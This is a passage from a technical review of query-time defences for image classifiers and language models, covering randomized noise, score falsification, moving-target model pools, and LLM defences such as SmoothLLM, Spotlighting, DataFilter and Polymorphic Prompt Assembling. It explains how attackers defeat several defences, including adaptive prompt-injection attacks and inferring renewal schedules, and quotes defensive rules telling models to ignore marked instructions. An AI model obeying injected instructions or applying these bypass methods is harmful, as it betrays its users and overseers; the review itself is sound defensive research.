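Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, add noise to the features at intermediate layers. Their defense needs access to the network's internals, so it doesn't have the form f(t(x)). In their analysis, feature noise misleads the attacker most at layers where the margin is highly sensitive to the features relative to the pixels. This relative sensitivity rises as the image approaches the wrong class, so the noise interferes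 more as the attack gets closer to succeeding.

They compared feature noise with input noise at similar benign accuracy, on ordinary ImageNet networks attacked with 10,000 Square Attack queries. Each cell again gives benign accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Network | No defence | Input noise | Feature noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 74.2% / 0.0% | 71.4% / 17.8% | 71.2% / 22.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.4% / 0.2% | 78.5% / 39.8% | 78.4% / 41.5% |
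| ViT | 79.2% / 0.0% | 77.1% / 60.9% | 77.2% / 62.9% |
| DeiT | 82.0% / 0.0% | 79.6% / 66.0% | 79.8% / 69.0% |

The choice of network matters far more here than where the noise is added. The vision transformers ViT and DeiT kept about three times the accuracy of VGG19.

The attacker in this table did not average repeated answers. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 kept 52.9% accuracy with input noise and 54.5% with feature noise after 1,000 queries, with benign accuracy near 95% for both. When the attacker used ten times as many queries and averaged ten answers per comparison, accuracy fell to 13.3% and 21.1%. Under the same averaging attack, VGG19 kept 3.2% with input noise and 23.1% with feature noise. Feature noise holds up better, but neither version withstands an attacker who can send enough queries to average the answers.

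Ali and colleagues compared feature noise with cropping on just 200 ImageNet photographs. Feature noise gave 75.0% benign accuracy and 24.5% robust accuracy, while cropping gave 72.5% and 31.5%. The difference in robust accuracy amounts to 14 photographs.

### Altering the scores instead

Several rival defences leave the input alone and falsify the scores, keeping the top class the same. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (2022) reshapes the reported margin so that changes that help the attack often seem to hurt it. An attacker who gets stuck can start accepting changes that seem to hurt the attack. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, and Fu and colleagues both describe attacks that switch direction in this way. On one ImageNet network, the switch cut the accuracy of the simpler version of Adversarial Attack on Attackers from 79.9% to 17.5%.

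**Dashed Line Defense.** Fu and colleagues designed this defence to mislead the attacker in both directions. With their settings, a true margin r between 0 and 6 becomes either

1.8 + 0.7r or 1.8 − 0.3r,

depending on which of many narrow, alternating bands r falls in. A true margin of 3.1 is reported as 0.87. If the attacker lowers it to 2.9, the service reports 3.83, and at 2.8 it reports 0.96. Both improvements look like setbacks, so the attacker rejects them.

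The evaluation used four versions of Square Attack, each with 2,500 queries, on ImageNet photographs that the undefended model had classified correctly. The first column of results gives benign accuracy, and the second gives the lowest accuracy under any of the four attacks.

| Network | Input noise of 0.02 | Dashed Line Defense | No defence, annealing attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 95.8% / 53.1% | 100% / 60.9% | 58.1% |
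| RegNet-Y | 95.7% / 53.8% | 100% / 66.3% | 61.5% |
| MaxViT-T | 97.5% / 73.0% | 100% / 81.4% | 78.0% |

Dashed Line Defense beats input noise by 8 to 12 points without reducing benign accuracy, even though none of the four attacks averaged repeated answers, which would have weakened the noise defence. But Dashed Line Defense's lowest figures come from an annealing attack, which sometimes accepts steps that appear to make things worse. The last column shows that this attack is weak even against an undefended model. The standard attack, by comparison, left the undefended WideResNet-50 with 1.6% accuracy.

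The formula allows a better attack. The rising branch always reports at least 1.8 and the falling branch at most 1.8, so an attacker can tell from the reported number which branch produced it. An attacker who sees 0.87 can compute (1.8 − 0.87)/0.3 = 3.1 and recover the true margin. The same method works for larger margins after subtracting a multiple of 6. None of the four attacks does this. An attacker who knows the settings could undo the defence without any extra queries, so its protection depends on keeping them secret.

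Randomising the choice of branch would not help. Fu and colleagues reject it because an attacker could repeat a query until both values appeared. They say this would take five queries on average, but if the two values are equally likely, it would take three.

**Gradient Confusion.** Javeri and colleagues choose the returned probabilities so that the gradient an attacker infers from them points away from the true one. This adds about 15% to inference time. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack with 1,000 queries succeeded on 99% of images with no defence, 81% with input noise and 31% with Gradient Confusion. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the corresponding rates for a gradient-estimating attack were 87%, 46% and 36%. The input noise was a weak baseline because its level was only 0.01, half the lightest level in the table from Qin and colleagues, though it lowered benign accuracy by at most one point.

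The mechanism is also less complete than its name suggests. Over ten CIFAR-10 images, the inferred direction was off by 25 to 28 degrees on average. At 28 degrees, by the paper's formula, a random-search attacker taking very small steps would make the wrong choice about 28/180 = 16% of the time, compared with 44% in the noise example above. Unlike noise, this error doesn't average out, but an attacker who is right about 84% of the time should still make progress.

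The adaptive tests left out input noise and were too weak to be conclusive. On a vision transformer, the ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of images protected by Gradient Confusion. Both adaptive attacks did worse, with success rates of 24.0% for averaging answers and 30.1% for switching direction. Averaging could not have helped, because the defence returns the same scores every time.

Random Logit Scaling, proposed by Dashtbani and colleagues, multiplies the model's raw class scores, called logits, by a random factor for each query. In CIFAR-10 tests by Javeri and colleagues, it cut Square Attack's success rate to 47% with no loss of benign accuracy. Because the factor is the same for every class, an attacker can cancel it by dividing one gap between logits by another. This requires scores for at least three classes, and it fails when a large factor pushes the reported probabilities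 so close to 0 and 1 that the gaps can't be recovered.

### Services that return only a label

A service can avoid score-based attacks by returning only labels. An attacker can still search for a class boundary using the labels, but this takes thousands of queries instead of dozens. Altering scores does not affect this search, as Dashtbani and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both acknowledge. Defenses that alter scores are therefore useful only where customers need scores, and those customers receive falsified ones.

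Input noise can still help, because a label-only attack relies on labels near the decision boundary and noise makes them unreliable. Nguyen and colleagues tested one such attack, SignFlip, on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50. Input noise raised robust accuracy from 20.5% to 85.5% and lowered benign accuracy from 97.7% to 93.5%. Another defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers, left robust accuracy at 20.4%. Randomising only the low-confidence answers exploits the same reliance on labels near the boundary.

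Label-only attacks can be as serious a threat as score-based ones. Ali and colleagues found the score-based Square Attack more effective than label-only attacks against randomized inputs, but Nguyen and colleagues found that another label-only attack, RayS, beat the score-based ones even with defences in place.

### Retries and borrowed attacks

An attacker who sees only labels can also resubmit the same image until the model misclassifies it. When Lucas and colleagues tried this against randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10, accuracy kept falling with each retry, even with 100 copies per vote, and dropped below that of a version with fixed noise.

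Using the same noise for every query stops these retries, but it also lets the attacker compare two images without random error again. A service could instead compute the noise from the image, so that only an exact repeat gets the same noise. The attacker could then change one pixel by a single colour step before each repeat and keep averaging the answers.

In a transferred attack, the attacker builds the perturbation offline on another model, so noise in the target's responses doesn't affect the search. Noise then helps only if it disrupts the finished perturbation. Qin and colleagues leave out transferred attacks because these usually assume a substitute model trained on the target's own data, which is hard to obtain. That reason is weaker when the service runs a lightly modified public model, because the attacker can download the original. Nguyen and colleagues and Ali and colleagues also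 leave transferred attacks to future work, so none of these robust accuracies covers them.

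## Is a query-time transformation a moving-target defence?

A random query-time transformation is a moving-target defence only in a weak sense, and a fixed filter isn't one at all. Random transformations make individual answers change from query to query, but the average answer stays the same as long as the service draws from the same transformations with the same probabilities. Gradient attacks target that average, as do query attacks that make many queries.

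### An idea from network security

NIST's glossary entry defines *moving target defense* as controlled change across several dimensions of a system. It is meant to make the system harder to understand, shorten attackers' "window of opportunity" and make probing and attacking it take more effort.

In *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense*, Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2019) compare moving-target defence to the shell game, in which a player guesses which of three shuffled cups hides a pea. They trace the strategy to work on fault tolerance in the 1970s and report that research grew quickly after a US government programme promoted the idea in 2009. The strategy assumes that no system can be perfectly secure, but that a defender can make the remaining weaknesses hard to find. For example, a defender can change a server's network address so that an attacker's earlier map of the network is out of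 date.

A well-known example is address space layout randomisation, which loads the parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory, so an attack that relies on a particular address usually fails. Cho and colleagues cite a survey of 120 security experts in which techniques that randomise memory layouts or instruction sets did best on cost and effectiveness, and network randomisation did worst.

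The designer of a moving-target defence has to decide what moves, how it moves and when. In a query-time defence, the transformation t moves. The designer needs a rule for picking the next t, such as a random draw from a list of crops. The change could happen at every query, after every thousand queries or once a night, and this timing determines how long an attacker can use what they have learned. Cho and colleagues distinguish moving-target defence from deception, which deliberately feeds attackers false information. By that standard, a defence that falsifies a model's scores is closer to deception.

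### Why an unchanging model is an easy target

Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier gets 2% of ordinary photographs wrong. An attacker submits photographs until one gets a wrong answer, which takes 50 tries on average, and then submits the same photograph again and again. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, uses this attack to argue that models have to keep changing after deployment. If r is the classifier's error rate and the attacker can send m queries, the error rate under attack is about

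(m − 1/r) / m.

With 10,000 queries, the result is 99.5%. Halving r to 1% lengthens the search to only 100 tries and lowers the result to 99%. Adversarial training doesn't help, because the photographs contain no perturbation.

Randomness gives only limited protection. An attacker can look for an input on which the right class isn't the model's most common answer. The model then gets that input wrong more than half the time, however often the attacker repeats it, and a majority vote over many runs would get it wrong nearly every time. Goodfellow concludes that any fixed model, including a random one, is a "sitting duck" once an attacker has found a weak point.

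Goodfellow suggests a minimal example of a model that moves, one that stores every input and refuses to answer repeats. The attacker then needs a new mistake for every query, so the error rate stays at 2% or below. This defence changes only what the service stores, not the model's weights. An attacker can easily defeat it by altering one pixel before each repeat, or by using a copy of the model to collect thousands of different mistakes in advance. A spam filter that refused repeats would also fail whenever two customers received the same legitimate newsletter.

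Goodfellow offers it as a "hello world" example, and the paper reports no experiments. Goodfellow hopes for a model that updates so unpredictably that an attacker who once had a full description of it soon knows little about it. He doubts that changing the model would be enough on its own and expects the defence to also need query limits and the option of refusing to answer.

### Choosing from a fixed pool of models

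Most moving-target designs for machine learning change the model and leave the input alone. *Towards moving target defense for IoT malware detection* (Ryan, Kurlandski and Mathews, 2026) divides them into two groups. "Naive" designs switch among a fixed pool of models, while "full" designs keep building new models to replace the old ones during service. Of 122 papers of interest, only four described a full design.

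*MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) is a naive design that clearly illustrates what switching can achieve. It trains a convolutional network (CNN), a plain layered network (MLP) and a recurrent network (HRNN) on MNIST's handwritten digits. For each query, the service picks one of them at random. The attacker knows all three and has prepared one attack against each, computed as a single gradient step of size 0.3 on that network.

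They treat the choice as a game in which the owner moves first by setting the probability of using each network. The attacker works out those probabilities by watching the service, then picks the attack that works best against them. Each cell below gives the share of images on which an attack succeeds. The last two rows follow from the first three.

| Network that answers | Attack on the CNN | Attack on the MLP | Attack on the HRNN |
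|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 88.4% | 52.5% | 25.4% |
| MLP | 63.6% | 98.0% | 61.9% |
| HRNN | 64.3% | 75.9% | 90.4% |
| Each a third of the time | 72.1% | 75.5% | 59.2% |
| CNN 27.4%, MLP 6.1%, HRNN 66.5% | 70.8% | 70.8% | 70.8% |

The best single network for the owner is the CNN, which the attacker can fool 88.4% of the time. Choosing among the networks uniformly at random lowers the attacker's best result to 75.5%. The mixture in the last row lowers it only to 70.8%, and no other mixture does better, because all three attacks then work equally well. (The paper's text gives the last two figures as 76% and 70%.)

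The 70.8% applies when every query is an attack. MTDeep's actual game also rewards accuracy for ordinary users, and maximises

α × (accuracy under attack) + (1 − α) × (benign accuracy),

where α is the probability that a query comes from an attacker. At α = 0 the solution is to use the CNN every time, because its benign accuracy of 99.1% is the highest. Moving some of the probability to the HRNN, whose benign accuracy is 98.7%, costs ordinary users very little. By the figures in the paper, it starts to pay once attacks make up about 1.6% of queries.

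Choosing a network at random can also weaken the defence. After adversarial training, the CNN was the best single network, with a worst-case fooling rate of 20%. Choosing uniformly among the three networks raised that rate to 23%, because they included one that the strongest attack fooled 40% of the time. A mixture of roughly 60% CNN and 40% MLP would lower the rate to 16%. These differences are uncertain, since Sengupta and colleagues ran the strongest attack on only 20 images.

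How much switching helps depends on how differently the networks respond to the same attack. Sengupta and colleagues call this differential immunity. For each attack they compute

(highest fooling rate − lowest fooling rate + 1) / (highest fooling rate + 1),

with the rates in per cent, and they take the smallest result over all attacks. It comes from the attack on the CNN, where (88.37 − 63.63 + 1) / 89.37 = 0.29. A value near 1 would mean that every attack works on some network and hardly at all on another. Six well-known ImageNet networks reached only 0.34. Against fixed overlays that fool a network on most images, the best mixture of those six kept 42% accuracy, while the best single network kept 22%. The same mixture classifies about 92% of unattacked images correctly, compared with 95.5% for the most accurate network.

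The game leaves out the most obvious attack, in which an attacker who knows all three networks computes one perturbation against their weighted average. This amounts to EOT applied to models. In *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Yan and Tan (2019) object that with so few known candidates, an attacker may well find an image that all of them misclassify, and they call MTDeep's approach a "weak form of MTD".

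The best mixture may also rarely switch models. StratDef, a framework for malware detectors, lets the owner choose a varied set of models and a rule for switching among them. Ryan and colleagues worked through its settings for a strong attacker who attacks often. In one configuration, StratDef uses one model 98.6% of the time and a second model the rest of the time.

### Renewing the pool

Song and colleagues designed a system, now known as DeepMTD, for cars that read road signs. Cars of the same model normally run the same classifier, so an attacker can buy one, extract the classifier's weights and prepare stickers that fool every car of that model. DeepMTD has each car make its own classifiers. It adds random noise to the factory classifier's weights, retrains the noisy copy until its accuracy recovers, and repeats this until it has, for example, 20 different classifiers. That took about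 45 minutes on a small computer made for vehicles, and an electric car could do it overnight while charging.

All the models classify each road sign, and the system uses the most common answer. Any disagreement can count as evidence of an attack, in which case the car may ask the driver. Attacks computed on the factory model fooled a single newly trained model only 7% to 17% of the time. With enough models in the vote, DeepMTD gave the right answer on up to 98% of attacked images from CIFAR-10 and a set of German road signs.

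These results overstate how well DeepMTD would work against a determined attacker. The tests used the Carlini–Wagner attack at its weakest setting, which makes minimal perturbations that transfer poorly between models. Song and colleagues found that larger perturbations fooled a new model more often. The attacker also didn't use the published recipe to build their own pool of models and attack them all at once. Ryan and colleagues report that a later version of the paper analyses attackers who train against several models.

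Using disagreement among the models to detect attacks flagged more than 20% of unattacked images on CIFAR-10. Running 20 models per image also takes a lot of computation, although stopping early when the first few agreed cut the average to between three and eight.

*Morphence* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) replaces its pool of ten models after a fixed number of queries, which was 1,000 in the tests. The system makes each model by adding noise to a base model's weights and retraining the copy on images that are shifted or rotated differently for each copy. It then trains some of the models on adversarial examples. Every model in the pool classifies each query, and the service returns the most confident answer.

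*Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) adds a detector that sends unusual-looking inputs to the adversarially trained models and the rest to the ordinary ones. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with nine of the ten models adversarially trained.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Morphence | Morphence-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 75.4% | 82.7% | 83.3% |
| Fast gradient sign | 20.0% | 36.6% | 38.8% | 46.8% |
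| PGD | 10.1% | 14.5% | 10.3% | 28.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.3% | 1.3% | 40.9% | 45.1% |
| SPSA | 39.0% | 59.1% | 62.8% | 70.1% |

The first three attacks used the gradients of the base model. Morphence never uses that model to answer queries, so these were transferred attacks, which probably explains the large gain against the Carlini–Wagner attack. SPSA estimates gradients by querying the service, and against it Morphence was less than four points ahead of adversarial training. The perturbation budget was also almost ten times the usual 8/255.

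The PGD row shows that movement contributed little. Morphence did no better than the undefended model because it sent almost all the attacked images to ordinary models, which misclassified them with high confidence. Morphence-2.0 renews its pool in the same way as the original, but did better because of its detector.

Amich and Eshete also measured the effect of renewal directly by collecting attacks that had fooled the first pool and trying them on the next four. About 87% of these attacks no longer worked on MNIST, but only 21% stopped working on CIFAR-10, so an attacker could reuse most of them there. The MNIST figure is based on few images, because Morphence had already classified almost 98% of the SPSA attacks correctly.

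The timing of renewal also matters. Suppose a service receives a million queries a day and replaces its pool every 1,000 queries. Each pool then lasts 86 seconds, and an attacker who sends 1% of the traffic gets ten queries per pool, too few for most query attacks. But producing new pools that often at DeepMTD's speed would keep more than 30 vehicle computers busy continuously, which brings back the retraining workload that a query-time defence is supposed to avoid. On a quiet service, the attacker may send most of the 1,000 queries, far more than Square Attack needed on average against an undefended classifier.

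Sardino, a later system from DeepMTD's designers, produces new models much faster than DeepMTD does. As Ryan and colleagues describe it, a second network turns random numbers into the weights of up to 100 classifiers. This takes milliseconds, so Sardino can use a new set of classifiers for every video frame. It doesn't check their accuracy, because checking 100 of them took 7.2 seconds.

Ryan and colleagues count Sardino as a full design because no classifier stays in service for long. But the network that produces the classifiers stays the same while the car is in use. An attacker who extracted that network could generate any number of classifiers and attack their average, so replacing classifiers frequently doesn't guarantee that an attacker's old knowledge stops being useful. In that respect Sardino is more like a random transformation than a model that keeps learning.

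### Tests on malware detectors

Rashid and Such (2023) tested MTDeep, DeepMTD, Morphence and their own StratDef in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*. The detectors use a list of a program's features, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls, to decide whether it is malicious. The attacker adds features from harmless programs to a piece of malware, and sometimes removes features, until the detector labels it harmless. The attacker sees only the label for each query and doesn't know that the detector uses a moving-target defence.

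On average, this attack got 72% of malware samples past the defences on DREBIN (a set of Android programs), 69% on SLEIPNIR (a Windows set) and 90.3% on AndroZoo (a newer Android set). Most defences failed within 100 queries on the Android sets and 150 on the Windows one. These averages are not for moving-target designs alone, because they cover every defence in the study, including two kinds of voting and an adversarially trained network. StratDef did much better than average on DREBIN, letting through about 20% of samples.

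Rashid and Such also tested movement more directly by submitting each successful sample 100 times to see how often it worked again. It worked every time against MTDeep, DeepMTD and Morphence. Against StratDef, it worked about 54% of the time on SLEIPNIR and AndroZoo, and every time on DREBIN. The solution to MTDeep's game was a single model for these datasets, and DeepMTD renews its models only when the system is idle. Morphence does change, but only after a query budget well above 100.

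Rashid and Such easily estimated Morphence's budget, about 1,000 queries between renewals, by sending it the same input thousands of times and noting when the answer changed. An attacker who knows the budget can finish an attack before the next renewal. Rashid and Such recommend triggering renewals by time or at random, so that users' queries don't control the schedule.

Ryan and colleagues reply that the study used the original version of each tool and so missed much better designs, including Sardino. They add that it is unclear how often, if at all, the DeepMTD models were renewed during the tests. The study also left out MTDroid, a 2024 design for Android malware that retrains its whole pool after a series of queries or too many failures.

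The reply is right that Rashid and Such didn't test every design, so their results can't rule out moving-target defence in general. But their results still stand for the designs they did test. MTDroid also doesn't look ready to deploy. Ryan and colleagues themselves ask how a deployed detector could count its failures, since it has by definition missed them, and how anyone would label the new samples that MTDroid adds to its training data.

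### Where input transformations fit

The same questions apply to a transformation t. The table sorts the possibilities by what an attacker can study now and still use later.

| Transformation | What changes | What the attacker can keep using | Moving target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed filter, such as JPEG | Nothing | The filtered model | No |
| Secret filter that never changes | Nothing | Whatever queries reveal about it | No |
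| New random draw for every query | Each answer | The average over all draws | Weakly |
| Random draws from a set that changes over time, or under a secret key that changes | Each answer and the average | Whatever works both before and after the change | Yes, if old attacks stop working |

A fixed filter is harder to learn if it is kept secret, but it is still not a moving target. The same is true of a service that resets its random number generator to one secret value before every prediction.

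Per-query randomness arguably qualifies as a moving-target defence in the full sense. NIST's definition requires uncertainty, a shorter window of opportunity and more effort for the attacker, but does not require the probabilities to change. Noise on the input does increase the effort of query attacks. Sengupta and colleagues use the term for MTDeep, whose networks and probabilities both stay fixed, and other researchers use it for randomised prompts to language models. Nobody disputes that memory-layout randomisation is a moving-target defence, though it also draws from a fixed and publicly known range.

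An attack written for one memory layout usually fails on the others, and the attacker has no average layout to aim at. But a single image perturbation can work on almost every random draw of the transformation. The attack by Athalye and colleagues on random resizing and padding fooled the model ten times out of ten on every image. A perturbation that worked on 80% of draws would succeed all ten times only 11% of the time, so each of theirs must have worked on nearly every size and position the service could choose.

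This also limits what a changing key can achieve. If the service picked one secret size and position each night and used it all the next day, the attack just described would still succeed, because it works on nearly every size and position. The attacker could also compare answers without random error, since the crop would stay fixed all day. A better design would keep drawing at random for every query and change the set of transformations from time to time, for instance by replacing crops with rotations or blurs.

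Song and colleagues invoke Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. An attacker who knows every set the owner might use can average over all of them. Changing sets then helps only if no single perturbation works well on most of them. The change must also leave ordinary answers intact.

Changing t has one clear advantage over renewing a pool of models, which is that it takes no training if the classifier already copes with the new transformation. An owner could therefore change t every hour, and so could a customer who reaches the model only through an API. The owner can also easily test whether the change helps, using the method Amich and Eshete used on their pools. The owner saves a few hundred attacks that succeed against the current transformation and tries them again after the change. If most still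 work, as they did on CIFAR-10, the change has barely hindered the attacker.

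## Does the approach work for language models?

Prompt transformations stop many ready-made attacks on language models, often without making the model much worse for ordinary users. Most of these transformations fail against an attacker who keeps trying and adjusts to the model's replies.

A service built on a large language model (LLM) usually assembles the model's input from several sources, including a system prompt with the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and often retrieved material such as emails or web pages. A service that also lets the model take actions, such as sending an email, is called an agent. A query-time defence changes part of the assembled text before it reaches the model, so it still has the form f(t(x)).

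### What changes with text

An LLM reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can't change a token by 8/255 and has to replace it or add others. The change also isn't limited by a budget ε, because an attacker can usually add as much text as they like. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) note in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that searching for a single effective string can take hours on several graphics cards. Adversarial training would have to repeat that search throughout training, so a defence that doesn't change the weights is more attractive.

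Transforming an input without changing its meaning is harder with text than with images, where a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after being shifted by one pixel. Changing one letter of a text can reverse an instruction, for example by turning "do not pay this invoice" into "do now pay this invoice".

The attack may also be an ordinary sentence. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars, which is harmless when the account holder types it but an attack when it appears in a document the model is processing. The words are the same in both cases, so a defence has to take into account where they came from. The request also contains no fragile perturbation that a transformation could disrupt, so a good paraphrase preserves the attack.

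A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection plants an instruction in text the model is supposed to treat as data, and the model follows it instead of doing its real task. Researchers mostly report the attack success rate, so lower is better for the defender.

### Paraphrasing and re-splitting

Jain and colleagues tested two transformations against jailbreaks that end in a computer-optimised string of 20 tokens. In the first, ChatGPT paraphrases each prompt before it reaches the protected model. The paraphrase is meant to keep the request but remove the string. The table gives attack success on three small open models.

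| Model | Request with the string | The same, paraphrased | Request without the string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the adversarial string's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It helped little with Alpaca, because Alpaca answers nearly any harmful request even without the string. The small improvement on Alpaca came from ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing and sometimes refused.

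Paraphrasing gave ordinary users worse answers. Performance on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, fell by about 10% for Vicuna and 15% for Guanaco. This was partly because ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing, occasionally answered the question instead of rewording it. Attackers can also target the paraphraser. Jain and colleagues showed that an attacker who has its weights can write a prompt that still works after paraphrasing.

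The other transformation changes only how the text is split into tokens. A tokeniser builds long tokens by merging shorter pieces, and this defence skips a random share of the merges, so "studying" might become "study" and "ing". Skipping 40% of them worked best. The defence made the attack less successful on Vicuna and Guanaco but not on Falcon, a third model. It also made the models more likely to answer harmful requests without an attack string, perhaps because their safety training had used normally split text. On AlpacaEval, Vicuna's win rate fell from 54.4% to 47.6% and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%. A customer who reaches the model through an API usually can't use this defence, because the provider splits the text.

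### Random typos and a vote

In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that randomly changing a tenth of the characters in an optimised string usually makes it fail. Their defence makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes q% of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a separate judge labels each answer as a jailbreak or not. The service takes a majority vote over the labels and returns one of the answers with the majority label. The judge is necessary because free-text answers rarely match word for word.

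The best-known string attack succeeded on 98% of harmful requests with Vicuna and 51% with Llama 2. Randomly replacing characters in more than six copies of the prompt reduced both rates to below 1%. With only two copies and 10% of characters changed (q = 10%), the rates were 13.9% for Vicuna and 3.1% for Llama 2. Attacked prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the attack string, so q = 10% changes 16 characters, about nine of them in the string.

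Suppose each altered copy defuses the attack with probability α. The vote stops the attack if at least half of the copies do so, which has probability

Σ (from t = N/2 to N) of C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t),

for even N, where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies from N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the attack gets through only 0.6% of the time. As with images, the vote makes things worse if too few copies defuse the attack. Robey and colleagues compute α by assuming that an attack fails exactly when at least k characters of its string change. Their guarantee therefore holds only for attacks that are fragile in this way, whereas randomised smoothing of images needs no such assumption.

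Jailbreaks in plain language are less fragile, since a sentence with a few typos still makes sense. SmoothLLM only halved the success rate of one such attack on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it reduced the rate 29-fold on GPT-3.5. An attack designed to defeat SmoothLLM did no better than the ordinary string attack. This is weak evidence of robustness, because Robey and colleagues computed the attack on a simplified stand-in for the defence, and many image defences looked strong under adaptive tests that were too weak.

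The service has to run the model N times per prompt, and the typos reduce accuracy. Changing 5% of characters lowered Llama 2's score from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9% on PIQA, a set of common-sense questions with two possible answers. Guessing would score 50%, so Llama 2 lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) calls this trade-off unfavourable and proposes rewrites that preserve the meaning.

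Robey and colleagues also tried answering the original prompt unless every copy produced a jailbreak. This restored full performance on an instruction-following test, and they report similar robustness. The robustness is hard to explain, because the rule as they describe it would answer the attacked prompt exactly when the typos had stopped the attack from working in the copies.

### Marking text that the model shouldn't obey

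In Spotlighting, a method developed at Microsoft, the service changes untrusted text to make its origin obvious, rather than to break the attack. The system prompt tells the model never to obey text marked this way. Hines and colleagues tested three versions, mainly on GPT-3.5.

Delimiting puts symbols before and after the document, which roughly halved an attack success rate of about 60%. Datamarking replaces every space with a special character, so the mark runs through the whole text. It reduced attack success from about 50% to 3.1% when the model summarised documents, and to 8.0% when it answered questions about them. Encoding rewrites the document in base64, a standard way of storing data as letters and digits, and relies on the model to decode it. It reduced attack success to 0.0% for summaries and 1.8% for questions.

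Datamarking did not reduce GPT-3.5's accuracy on four language benchmarks. Encoding reduced it greatly, though GPT-4 still did well on most of the encoded tasks. Encoding may therefore appear to protect GPT-3.5 partly because the model cannot decode the document, much as heavy noise protects an image classifier by making images unrecognisable to it.

The test was also easy. All 1,000 documents were synthetic and contained variations of one simple instruction, to reply with a single keyword. An attack counted as successful only if the model abandoned its task completely, so a reply that summarised the document and also mentioned the keyword counted as a failed attack.

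Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting, because an attacker who learns the symbols can easily get around them. They recommend assuming that the system prompt has leaked and drawing a new marker for every request. If each marker has five characters from a set of 20, there are 3.2 million possible markers. Fixed delimiters are still a common baseline. *RAISED* (2026) uses them for comparison and notes that they need neither fine-tuning nor a second model.

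### Deleting the injected instruction

The closest counterparts to image purification are several recent defences that try to remove an injection before the model reads it. *PISanitizer* (2025) calls this prompt sanitisation and requires it to be effective, use little compute compared with running the protected model, and leave ordinary text unharmed.

The last requirement rules out deleting every command. An email titled "TODOs for the week" consists of commands, and a user who asks for a summary needs them. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore give their filter, a small LLM with 8 billion parameters, both the user's request and the untrusted text. They took 19,000 clean examples, added three versions of each with a simulated injection, and trained the filter to copy out the text without the injection. An early version that didn't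 see the request blocked every attack in one benchmark, but it also deleted many legitimate instructions. Other early versions made up text to replace what they had removed, the same fault that image purifiers show at high noise levels.

Their main test ran a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks carried out with tools. The "Standard attacks" column gives the highest success rate among four published attacks, and the last column gives the result of an automated attack that used knowledge of the defence.

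| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Standard attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 42.5% | 100% |
| Delimiters | 77.3% | 32.1% | 99% |
| Repeating the user's request after retrieved text | 82.5% | 21.8% | 95% |
| PromptArmor (a large LLM finds injections to delete) | 72.2% | 2.5% | 93% |
| DataFilter | 79.4% | 1.2% | 83% |

AgentDojo has 97 tasks, so DataFilter's loss of two percentage points is about two tasks and could be chance. PromptArmor's loss of nine tasks is more likely to be real. With GPT-4o, DataFilter added an estimated 1.0% to the bill and half a second to the running time, far less than a ten-copy vote, which costs ten times as much. However, the agent's developer has to extract a short version of the user's request, because DataFilter handles long requests badly.

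The adaptive attack succeeded against DataFilter 83% of the time, although the filter looks close to a solution against the standard attacks. Wang, Chen and colleagues consider it unrealistic for an attacker to know so much about the defence, but they regard the attack as a useful worst case and acknowledge that such attacks break the filter. Attacks they wrote by hand to mislead the filter succeeded at most 1% of the time, so an evaluation without the adaptive attack would have missed this weakness.

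Other designs differ mainly in how they choose what to delete. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) labels each token as injected or not and removes the injected ones. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) removes whole sentences. *CausalArmor* (2026) prompts an LLM to return only the facts in the tool's output that are relevant to the user's request.

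*SPILLWAY* (2026) deletes injections using fixed rules instead of a model, which saves computation. One of its rules matches the template that a benchmark uses for its injections, so a good score on that benchmark would be weak evidence that the system stops attacks written in other ways. A separate layer blocks harmful actions, and the deletion step helps the agent stay on the user's task.

### Polymorphic Prompt Assembling

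Fixed delimiters fail when an attacker works out where the service's instructions end and the user's text begins. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) introduces Polymorphic Prompt Assembling (PPA), which changes this boundary for every request. PPA draws a pair of separators at random from a list and places them around the user's text. It also draws a system prompt template that names the separators and tells the model to ignore instructions between them. The user's words stay the same, so PPA doesn't risk changing their meaning the way typos or paraphrases do.

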